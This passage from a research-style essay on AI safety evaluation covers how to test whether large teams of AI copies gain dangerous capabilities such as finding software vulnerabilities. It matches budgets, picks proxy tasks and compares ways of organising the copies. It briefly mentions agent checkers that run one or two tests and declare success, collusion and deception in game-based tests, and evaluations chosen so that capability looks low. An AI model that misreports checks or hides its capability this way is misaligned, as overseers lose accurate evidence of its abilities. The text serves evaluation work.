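Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers a question. In the other three, the model works with tools and builds on its earlier steps, so an attempt that stops too early achieves nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget across ten attempts beat spending it all on one only when each of the ten had 2 to 3 million tokens. If every copy needs that much, a fair comparison with a thousand independent copies requires 2 to 3 billion tokens. With a smaller budget, all thousand could fail at a task that one copy could finish with the whole budget.

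On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only twelve problems. The long run therefore matters more as models improve, because it may be the strongest of the three arms.

The large gain on HealthBench deserves some suspicion because the calculation picks the best of ten answers using the benchmark's own grading, which nobody would have in a real consultation. The long attempts also did not always use their whole budget. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, most failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. An evaluator running the three-arm design should therefore record both the number of tokens each arm was allowed and the number it used.

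### What a team can add at equal cost

There is a theoretical reason to expect the long run to beat the team. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single copy has in its context, and $M$ the messages that the members of a team would write on the basis of $C$. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

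where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In their experiments, copies answered questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens (the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer), one copy did as well as the best multi-agent set-up or better at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens.

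The inequality assumes that one copy could hold everything the team knows and make full use of it. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single copy when a long or noisy context makes it miss information. No copy can hold a billion tokens in its context, and agents with tools keep collecting new facts by running experiments, so the assumption is least plausible for large trials.

Results in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where a player has to work out the rules by trying things. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games, and the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. It would take 33 independent agents to match the team. In one game, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 trials but teams of five succeeded 65%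 of the time, so an inability argument based on the single-agent failures would have been wrong.

These teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the independent agents, so Park and colleagues also compared the two groups by tokens used. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents were ahead, because the teams were using tokens on communication that had not yet produced anything useful. Later the teams overtook them, and a pool of independent agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens to match the team of five. A trial at one small budget would have made communication look harmful, so evaluators should compare whole curves of performance against tokens.

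Even if communicating copies beat independent ones at equal tokens, they may not have used one another's findings. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence for a multiple-choice question and let them debate. They were right 18.2% of the time, while a vote among independent copies with about the same number of tokens was right 1.0% of the time. Replacing the messages with ones from debates about other questions raised accuracy to 24.8%, about what guessing among the four options would give. A large trial could include the same check by giving some copies a message board filled by a team working on something else.

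### What counts as an equal budget

No two arms will match in every respect. *PACE* lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to tools or verifiers. The evaluator should choose which to match before seeing any results.

The arms of a trial don't have to use exactly equal resources. To show that a team has an advantage, the arm it beats must have used at least as much of the matched resource. To show that the team has no advantage, an arm that used no more than the team must do equally well. The majority vote in the study by Choi and colleagues meets the second condition, since it did better with fewer tokens. The comparisons by Wang and colleagues are less clear. On a task in which agents developed an exploit for a web browser, the best of ten teams reached 7.00 on a 16-step scale and the best of 100 independent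 agents reached 6.00. Both arms had 100 agents working for the same time, but across the study team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents. On tasks where the ratio was high, showing that teams had an advantage at equal tokens would have required more agents in the independent arm.

Reading is the cost that grows fastest with the size of the team. Suppose $K$ copies debate for $T$ rounds, and in every round after the first, each reads the latest message from all the others. If $r$ is the share of a single answer's tokens that the copy writes itself, *PACE* calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

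$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers. For five copies, three rounds and $r=0.5$, this is 35. For a thousand copies and only two rounds, it is 501,500. An evaluator who compared that debate with a thousand independent answers would be giving the team about five hundred times as many tokens. Real teams can avoid most of this cost. The forum that Wang and colleagues used, for instance, showed agents a list of titles and let them choose which posts to open.

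Counting only output tokens leaves out all this reading. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the model read and wrote, which is the safer choice for teams. Models can often reuse text at a lower price once they have processed it, so it makes sense to record the cost in money too.

### Why clock time needs its own column

With equal tokens, the three arms take very different amounts of time. The table assumes that each copy writes a million output tokens a day, somewhat less than the average agent wrote in the 1,000-agent Fermat run.

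| Arm | Copies | Output tokens per copy | Total output tokens | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run | 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | About 2.7 years |
| Independent copies | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 day |
| Coordinated team | 1,000 | 1 million on average | 1 billion | 1 day, plus any waiting |

The long run would take 2.7 years to finish, so an evaluator can stop it after a few weeks and compare the curves up to that point. If the single copy matches the team with fewer tokens, the team has no advantage at equal compute. If it doesn't, the question stays open, because the single copy might have caught up if it had used the rest of its budget. At this scale, it is therefore easier to show with this design that extra copies add nothing than that they add something.

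*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* explains why time and cost come apart. If $c(o)$ is the cost of a step $o$ and $t(o)$ is the time it takes, then the total cost and the clock time are

$$C=\sum_{o}c(o),\qquad T=\max_{p}\sum_{o\in p}t(o),$$

where $p$ runs over every chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Every step adds to the cost, but only the slowest chain determines the time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this chain the critical path. Adding copies shortens the work only if it takes steps off that path.

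In one experiment in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for nine robots. When the experimenters replayed the team's work one step at a time, the answers stayed the same, but the search took 854 seconds on average instead of 481. A table of scores and tokens would show no difference between the two runs. *SwarmBench* (2026) offers a simple measure of this saving called parallelism gain, which is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the clock time. If a team's calls add up to 100 hours and the team finishes in 10 hours, its gain is 10.

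Whether each arm of the trial should get the same number of tokens or the same amount of time depends on the safety case. If the safety case assumes an attacker with a fixed amount of money, the cost of tokens matters. If it relies on defenders having time to respond, every arm should get the same clock time, as in the *Agensh* experiments. Reporting both tokens and time lets readers make either comparison.

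### Turning a curve into a number

Safety decisions often need a threshold, so evaluators have to reduce each curve to something they can compare with it. Let $s_A(x)$ be the score an AI system reaches after spending $x$, in tokens or money, and $s_H(x)$ the score people reach for the same money. There are four common summaries:

- **Score at fixed expenditure**: $s_A(\bar{x})$, for a chosen budget $\bar{x}$.
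- **Score at plateau**: $s_A(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the point beyond which extra spending improves the score by less than some small amount.
- **Expenditure at fixed score**: $\inf\{x : s_A(x)\ge\bar{s}\}$, the least the system has to spend to reach a chosen score $\bar{s}$.
- **Expenditure horizon**: $\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$, the largest budget at which the system still does at least as well as people.

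Score at fixed expenditure works for teams without change, provided $x$ is the whole team's spending. The three-arm design applies this metric to three curves at once. The metric's weakness is that the result depends on the budget $\bar{x}$, as the reversal in the ARC-AGI-3 results shows, so $\bar{x}$ should be at least as much as the attacker in the safety case could afford.

Expenditure at fixed score is probably the most useful measure for an inability argument. If $\bar{s}$ is the score at which the capability becomes dangerous, the formula gives the expenditure a particular team needs to reach it. The evaluator can calculate this for each configuration and report the lowest figure. If no configuration reaches $\bar{s}$, the trial shows only that the tested configurations would need more than the largest budget tried.

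The plateau is harder to use. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, at the end of the test, a tenfold increase in tokens raises the score by less than one percentage point. On the capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had reached that point at 50 million tokens. Plateaus are even harder to use with teams, which can use more compute either by running longer or by adding copies, because the score may level off with one but still rise steeply with the other. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 50 independent agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did, but teams of ten kept improving for longer, so an evaluator who stopped where the independent agents levelled off would have missed the teams' later gains.

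The expenditure horizon suits a single agent on a task where progress is gradual and people's costs are known. For example, an agent might be better value than an expert for the first $3,000 spent on speeding up a program and worse value after that, which gives a horizon of $3,000. For a thousand copies, the human baseline would have to cover projects that occupy large groups of people for months, and hardly anyone will pay for that. The horizon also has no finite value if the team does better than people at every budget. The other three measures are more practical for large teams.

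### The 45-agent vulnerability search

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities is a good test of the three-arm design because its main result looks decisive. Anthropic asked a team of 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities and wrote 27 million tokens, while independent agents running the same model found 21 and wrote 6.5 million.

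The team therefore found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens, or roughly three times as many flaws per token. But the experimenters assigned the independent agents to particular sections of each project's core directories, while the team could look anywhere, and about half of the team's findings came from outside the core. When Anthropic counted only findings in the core, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per finding. Park and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether communication improves efficiency.

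The team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have had about 64. If half of those were in the core, the comparison at equal tokens is about 32 against 21. Chance could explain a gap of that size. But the calculation counts all the team's tokens, including those spent outside the core, so it understates the team's efficiency in the core. The published figures are compatible with either no benefit from teamwork or a substantial one.

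Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods are largely complementary. But the independent agents found only 21, so the team had rediscovered more than half of them. The nine it missed matter more for a safety case, because they show that even a team of 45 with four times the tokens did not find everything the model could find in code the team was free to search. An attacker could use both methods and find 275 vulnerabilities.

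A matched trial would give every arm the same directories and the same 27 million tokens. In the long-run arm, one agent would get all the tokens. In the independent arm, 45 agents would get 600,000 each and search wherever they liked. In a further arm, 45 agents would each receive a separate part of the code, as Anthropic's independent agents did. The team's forum posts and peer review would count toward its 27 million tokens, as would the text its agents read. Since the aim is to find many flaws rather than one best answer, each arm would be scored on the total number of different valid flaws its agents found. The same judge would assess all the findings without knowing which arm they came from.

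Each arm would also need several runs. With counts as low as 21, two runs of the same set-up could easily differ by six or seven. The members of a team also influence one another, so a team of 45 is only one observation. If the independent agents matched the team once they could choose where to search, that freedom would explain most of Anthropic's result. If the agents with assigned parts matched the team, dividing the code would be enough to explain the result. If the team still found more than both groups and the single agent with 27 million tokens, that would be evidence that its agents found more because they shared what they had learned.

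## Which tasks can show what many copies can do?

A comparison between one copy and many will find a difference only if the task gives the extra copies something useful to do. The choice of task also matters for human groups. In *The Task Space*, a 2026 study of teamwork, 1,231 people did 20 different tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* reports that whether groups did better depended on the task, and that the results varied widely. An evaluator who used only one of these tasks could have concluded either that teams help or that they don't, depending on the task.

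### Why common test suites leave out divisible work

Many safety evaluations rely on tasks like METR's, which measure a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons at both a 50% success rate and the 80% rate that AISI used. METR's task suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that doesn't split trivially into independent parts. It therefore counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It treats a search for specific items in 10 million words of text the same way. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

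This rule is sound for METR's purpose because the time horizon measures difficulty. Without the rule, evaluators could combine easy problems into a 1,000-hour task that takes no more skill than a one-hour one. But the rule also excludes the work where having many copies helps most, and some of that work is dangerous. For example, searching for software vulnerabilities is much like searching METR's haystack. A thousand copies with a two-hour horizon could attempt 2,000 hours of such searching at once, about a year's work for one person, but the time horizon would not reflect this.

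The rule allows projects like the Fermat proof, where finding a good way to divide the work is part of the difficulty. But METR's suite has too few tasks that long, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI estimates that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. If a thousand copies get a million tokens each, they have a billion in total, which is far more than an hour-long task needs, so most of the copies could only repeat one another's attempts.

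Independent copies would help most clearly on tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and there are fewer of these than one might expect. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task only six times, so GPT-5 may have a small chance of solving some of the tasks it always failed.

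### Four properties to look for

The task has to be divisible, or extra copies can only make more attempts at the whole. If the evaluator divides it, the trial doesn't test whether the copies could have divided it themselves.

How much the parts of a task depend on each other determines what kind of teamwork the trial measures. If no part depends on another, the trial mostly measures how much work a thousand copies can get through. If one copy's mistake can ruin another's work, the team also has to agree on how the parts fit together and notice when they don't.

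A reliable verifier lets agents reject bad results before others build on them, and lets the evaluator score the outcome. Extra copies, like the extra tokens in AISI's tests, probably help most where agents can check their own work. METR found that agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic tests. A suite with only automatically scored tasks therefore overstates what a team could do on other tasks.

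Tasks must also leave **room above a single copy's score**. If one copy with a large budget already gets 95%, a team can't gain much. A task that may be impossible is no use either, because every arm may score zero. The best tasks are those that one copy fails but evaluators know to be possible.

| Task | Divisible? | Do the parts depend on each other? | Verifier | Room above one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
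| Formal proof | Yes, once someone has found suitable lemmas | Strongly, but each lemma has an exact statement | Excellent | Large for long proofs |
| Finding flaws in code | Yes, almost without planning | Hardly at all | Good, especially if an exploit can be run | Large, but nobody knows the total number of flaws |
| Rebuilding a program | Partly, depending on the program | Often strongly | Excellent | Large for the biggest programs |
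| Open-ended research | Partly, and the division changes as results come in | Strongly | Slow and unreliable | Large, but hard to measure |
| Product design | Partly | Strongly | Human judgement | Large, but hard to measure |

Formal proof is an easier test of coordination than it looks, because exact statements let agents build on lemmas that nobody has proved yet, as they did on Prove2Me. Few other projects have parts that fit together so neatly, so the Fermat runs may overstate how well the same team would do at research.

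Searching for flaws is a good test of whether copies can divide up work. It is a poor test of how well they handle tasks where they rely on each other's results, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't disrupt the others' searches. It is still worth including because it is close to what attackers do.

Open-ended research and product design tasks are hard to score. The fantasy games that Anthropic's swarms built were consistently bad, so their quality was little help in judging which team was better. Experts can compare results without knowing which experimental arm produced them, but they are slow and often disagree. These tasks are better as a check on other tasks than as the main evidence.

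### MirrorCode

Rebuilding a program is one of the most promising kinds of task for large teams because its parts depend strongly on each other and it has an excellent verifier. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives an agent a working program and asks it to write a new one that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original on any input and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet.

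The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible ones will fail. Epoch AI also runs the tests on a separate machine without the original program, so the new one can't call it. The task is possible, because the original exists.

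Each attempt on the current leaderboard runs one agent in a simple harness, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. An evaluator therefore already has something like the long-run arm of a trial and can add the other arms. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, so a team of copies could save a lot of time.

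The 25 programs also differ in how easily they can be divided. A toolkit with 40 commands can be divided by command, but an interpreter for a programming language is probably harder to split because most of its parts depend on the same internal design. An evaluator could run the same team on both kinds of program and measure how much of the team's advantage remains when the parts depend more on one another.

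A trial with teams should report the share of tests passed as well as whether each program was solved. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, so even the best versions of gotree, which passed 2,000 out of 2,001, count as failures. Using that measure alone would miss large differences between teams that all fall short. Most of the programs are also open source, so the models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed at others they seemed to remember, but it can't rule out that memory helps. Three of the programs are private, and a trial could use more like them.

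When the benchmark launched, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Much stronger models have come out since, so before paying for a thousand copies, an evaluator should check that one copy of the model under test still scores low enough for more copies to show an improvement.

### Can copies pool scattered facts?

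When a team fails to write a proof or program, it is unclear whether its members lacked the skill or didn't tell one another what they knew. Psychologists separate the two with a test called a hidden profile, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. Each member of a group gets shared facts that favour a wrong answer, plus some private facts. Together, the private facts reveal the right answer, but no one knows which facts the others have.

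*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. The hill is the right choice, but no agent can work that out alone.

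Anthropic tried this on groups of four agents, with 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed two options in a scenario such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. If all four agents had flipped coins, at least three would have chosen correctly 31% of the time (5 in 16), so the other models' groups did at best slightly better than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

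Li and colleagues found a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Human groups have the same trouble. *Consilience* cites a review of many studies in which people spent far more time on what everyone already knew than on what only one of them knew.

These models can pool facts when the discussion rules make them share. On 18 of the tasks, groups running GPT-4.1 were right only 3.7% of the time in free discussion. Accuracy rose to 92.6% when Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts at the start. It rose to 80.0% under a milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, but didn't tell the agents that their information differed. An evaluator who had tested only free discussion would have wrongly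 concluded that the models couldn't pool facts, when the problem was poor elicitation.

Li and colleagues also report that discussion helped less in larger groups. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. But they used different tasks for different group sizes, and only five tasks for groups of seven. Groups of six also gained more than groups of five, so the trend may partly reflect differences between the tasks.

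A hidden profile can't show that a team beats one copy, because one copy with all the facts does best. It measures whether copies share what they find, which is something a large team has to do well. To give a team a chance to win, an evaluator could scatter the decisive facts through far more material than fits in one copy's context. A single copy would then have to read the material in pieces and might forget or overlook something, while each member of a team could keep track of its own part.

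### Most multi-agent tests are about something else

Evaluators have few ready-made tests of dangerous capabilities in teams of AI agents. A survey of about 500 papers identified 32 multi-agent evaluations. Of these, 26 measured whether agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and 5 measured collusion (some papers counted in more than one category). Only a few covered the dangers that AI companies' safety policies usually address: three measured persuasion, one autonomy and one AI research. The survey found none for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons.

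All five collusion tests used party games, such as Avalon, in which players belong to secret teams. An agent that deceives others in a game where everyone expects deception may not be able to do much harm elsewhere. The survey may have missed some tests, since it was a student project in which one person did all the sorting, and it cites nothing newer than 2025. The 26 papers on cooperation are still useful for learning how teams fail, but a safety case needs tasks that resemble an attack.

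### Choosing a safe stand-in for a dangerous task

Goemans and colleagues derive their proxy tasks from risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. They ask for evidence that the tasks are good indicators of the real ability and that the pass mark matches a level of skill that matters in practice. This evidence can come from experts or from experiments in which people with known skills attempt the tasks.

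To keep the work manageable, evaluators test the easiest risk models first. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains that a system that can't do the easiest harmful things is very unlikely to manage harder ones. This reasoning can fail for large teams of copies, because the order of difficulty may change. Checking ten million lines of code for a common mistake may be hopeless for one copy but easy for a thousand. A short puzzle that needs one clever idea may be almost as hard for the whole team as for a single copy. Evaluators should therefore rank the risk models again for teams and put large, divisible jobs near the top.

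*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which studies how much AI helps people do harm, proposes a more formal way to choose proxies. Researchers would describe each task along many dimensions, as *The Task Space* does with 24, and calculate how similar any two tasks are. Before using a proxy to draw conclusions about a dangerous task, they would have to show that it predicts performance on other safe tasks within a chosen range of similarity. The suggested standard is an out-of-sample $R^2$ above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on tasks not used to fit the prediction.

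That is a useful check, but a quarter is a low threshold for claiming that a catastrophe can't happen. The check would also be expensive for large teams, since each data point would be a trial with many copies. The 24 dimensions come from research on human teams, so they may miss some of what matters for a thousand identical copies.

A simpler question is how surprising a failure on the proxy would be if the team were in fact dangerous. Let $F$ be the event that the team fails the proxy. The failure supports the claim of inability only to the extent that the ratio

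$$\frac{P(F\mid \text{the team cannot do the dangerous task})}{P(F\mid \text{the team can do it})}$$

is greater than 1. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who weighed the evidence in a real safety case along these lines. They used rough categories instead of numbers because the probabilities are highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. They valued having to examine the evidence from different angles, but found the resulting ratings of little direct use.

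The ratio depends on the structure of the proxy. Suppose the real attack is a search through thousands of machines for one with a weak password, and the proxy is a single, well-protected machine. A thousand copies could fail the proxy and still carry out the attack, so the ratio is close to 1 and the failure is almost no evidence that they can't carry out the attack. The proxy therefore has to be at least as easy to divide among copies as the attack is. For the same reason, its parts should not depend on one another more than the attack's parts do, or the copies may fail because of coordination problems that a real attacker would not face.

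Agents should also get feedback at least as good as an attacker would get. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an exploit works, so a proxy task that reports only a final score is harder than the real one. If defenders would notice and block repeated attempts, the evaluator can include those defenders in the test only if the safety case can show that a real attacker would face them.

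Physical steps are the hardest to speed up by adding copies. A cell culture takes days to grow however many copies are waiting for it, although the copies can plan the next experiment in the meantime, or run several experiments at once if the attacker has the equipment. An evaluator could simulate the laboratory with realistic delays. It may be simpler to test only the planning, since a team that can't produce a workable plan can't succeed without help. A team that passes may still be unable to do the laboratory work, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

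In all four respects, the proxy may be easier for a team than the real task but must not be harder. A harmless model may pass an easy proxy, and after such a false alarm the developer needs a more realistic test or a different kind of safety argument.

Combined scores from proxies for separate steps may also fail to capture the full ability, because the skills interact. Goemans and colleagues give this warning about their template, which has one set of tasks for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. In a team of copies, some can search for flaws and pass them to others that write the exploits, so at least one proxy should cover everything from the search to the break-in.

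Goemans and colleagues also point out that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. With teams, a developer could easily do this without obvious cheating, by picking hard problems that can't be divided, running a thousand copies on them and truthfully reporting that the extra copies made no difference. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the proxies before the trial, and check in particular how well the work can be divided.

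## Which ways of organising the copies should be tested?

Even on a task that divides well, copies need a way to share out the work and combine their results, and a bad one can make a capable model fail. For example, Claude agents lost track of the Fermat proof until they had Prove2Me. An evaluator can't try every organisation with a thousand copies, so they have to choose a few good ones.

### Who can send information to whom

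**Independent copies** don't communicate with each other. Each gets the whole task or its own part, and a program or another copy combines the results. No copy has to wait for another, but a copy can't find out that the approach it is trying has already failed for another.

With **a lead and helpers**, one copy divides up the task, writes an assignment for each helper and reads the reports that come back. The lead can catch a helper's mistake before others rely on it. But the lead has to read every report, which comes to about 500,000 tokens if 999 helpers each send 500 tokens. Adding a middle layer reduces this load. A lead with 31 deputies, each directing 31 helpers, makes a team of 993 in which no copy reads more than 31 reports at a time.

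**Peers** have no lead. In a small group, each can read everything the others write, as in a debate. The number of pairs is $n(n-1)/2$, which rises from 45 for ten peers to 499,500 for a thousand. Large groups therefore post to a shared forum or database, and each copy reads only what it needs. This avoids the bottleneck of a single lead, but no copy is responsible for noticing that part of the job is missing.

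Many real teams combine different ways of organising. In the 1,000-agent Fermat run, a lead assigned the work while helpers shared their results through Git and a database.

Teams with the same channels can still divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises dividing it by what each agent needs to know, not by type of job. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows how the feature works. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordinating than on the work itself. An evaluator who copies the job titles of a human company may therefore get a weak team.

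Checking finished work is an exception, since a checker needs only the result and the criteria. But Anthropic warns that checkers often run one or two tests and declare success, so their instructions should require them to run every test.

The best way to organise the copies may also depend on the time limit. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared two groups given the same time to improve a machine-learning program. In one, helpers explored in parallel, and in the other, a team of experts consulted before each experiment. The helpers were more resilient and better suited to trying many simple changes quickly, while the experts deliberated more but were less stable.

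### A comparison of 260 configurations

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared these forms in a large controlled study. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tasks, tools and prompts. They joined the "independent" team's answers together without a vote or comparison. The "centralised" team had a lead and helpers, and the "decentralised" team debated until it reached a consensus. The "hybrid" team had a lead but also let helpers send each other some messages.

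The latest version of the paper, from 2026, covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which leaves 260 configurations. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Lead with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
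| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, but this average hides important differences between tasks. On the financial tasks, one helper could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. PlanCraft tasks can't be usefully divided in this way. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, one to check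 the inventory, which every agent could already see, and one to craft the wall. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

Adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This result held up best in the paper's statistical checks. Single-agent success was above this level on PlanCraft and below it on Finance Agent, so the difference between their results may not come only from how well the tasks divide. In an inability argument, a single copy usually fails almost every time, so this finding is no reason to skip the trial with a team.

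The most quoted figures in Kim and colleagues' paper are for "error amplification", which was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate extra computational work from the records of the runs, so 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination.

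Central checking reduced some mistakes. In centralised teams, which have a lead, agents overlooked facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. Nobody chose between the independent teams' answers, so their poor results are weak evidence of how independent copies would perform if a verifier selected the best result.

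The designs that Kim and colleagues compared may not have had equal reasoning budgets. They report that every design had the same budget, on average 4,800 tokens per trial. But they also report that single agents had five times as much success per token as hybrid teams, though the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%). This implies that the hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens. If so, the teams' gains are less impressive than they look and their losses are worse.

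**Predicting the best design.** The paper also fits a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the formula explains 37% of the variation in scores and picks the best of the five designs 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. However, these configurations used the same models and benchmarks as the ones used to fit the formula.

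The formula did much worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which the researchers ran on BrowseComp-Plus. For each model, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best. Evaluators therefore have to test several designs with a new model.

Ranking models by their single-copy scores wouldn't reliably show which performs best in a team. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by 45% to 34% when each worked alone, but each model's best team scored 48%.

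Most teams had three agents, plus a lead in some designs. A further test with two Gemini models used teams of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent has too little of a fixed budget left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

That is plausible for a budget of 4,800 tokens, which would give a thousand copies fewer than five tokens each. Agents in the 1,000-agent Fermat run wrote about two million tokens each. The study's largest team also had fewer than ten agents. The study's results help show which tasks suit which ways of organising the copies, but they don't show where large teams with large budgets stop improving.

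The study also used the same prompts for every design, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the organisation. However, this is unlikely to elicit each team's best performance, because an attacker would tailor the prompts to the team.

### Designing by hand or by search

An evaluator can design a team by hand in a day and will understand why each part is there. But Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams and then find that a single agent with a better prompt did as well.

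A hand-made design can also look better than it is if it is compared only with a weaker system. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) gave each document in a collection its own helper and had another model combine the findings. This team of models scored 58.1 out of 100 on questions about the whole collection, while a standard search system scored 33.0. But a single model that received all the documents at once scored 68.0. The team cost only 38% as much as the single model, partly because its helpers ran a cheaper model.

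Automated search replaces the designer's guesses with trial and error. *OptiMAS* (2026) describes methods ranging from those that rewrite only the agents' prompts, leaving the organisation unchanged, to those that rewrite the whole program. Between these are methods that rearrange the steps and connections between agents. In one method, ADAS, a model writes new agent designs as Python programs and adds each tested design to an archive. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) ran ADAS for comparison, with four new designs per generation and four runs of each design.

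Giving a search more freedom allows better designs but makes them harder to find. In experiments reported in *ADIAS* (2026), a search over unrestricted code got a strong result on one benchmark but didn't consistently beat narrower methods, because useful designs are rare among all possible programs. *ADIAS* uses knowledge of the task to steer the search. According to *OptiMAS*, systems that rewrite their own code often produce versions that don't run, while searches over the order of steps tend to produce chains of agents that each call the model only once. These chains are very different from a thousand agents working for a day.

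Evaluators may be able to search for good ways of organising the copies on cheap tasks and reuse what they learn. Song, Yue and Pang (2026), in *ABSTRAL*, kept their design knowledge in a text document, which their system revised after comparing records of different runs. When they reused the document on a new kind of task, the first version there did as well as the third version from a search that started from nothing. For a dangerous capability, this suggests developing the way the copies are organised on safe, inexpensive tasks and using the expensive proxies only for the last adjustments.

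### Letting the model organise itself

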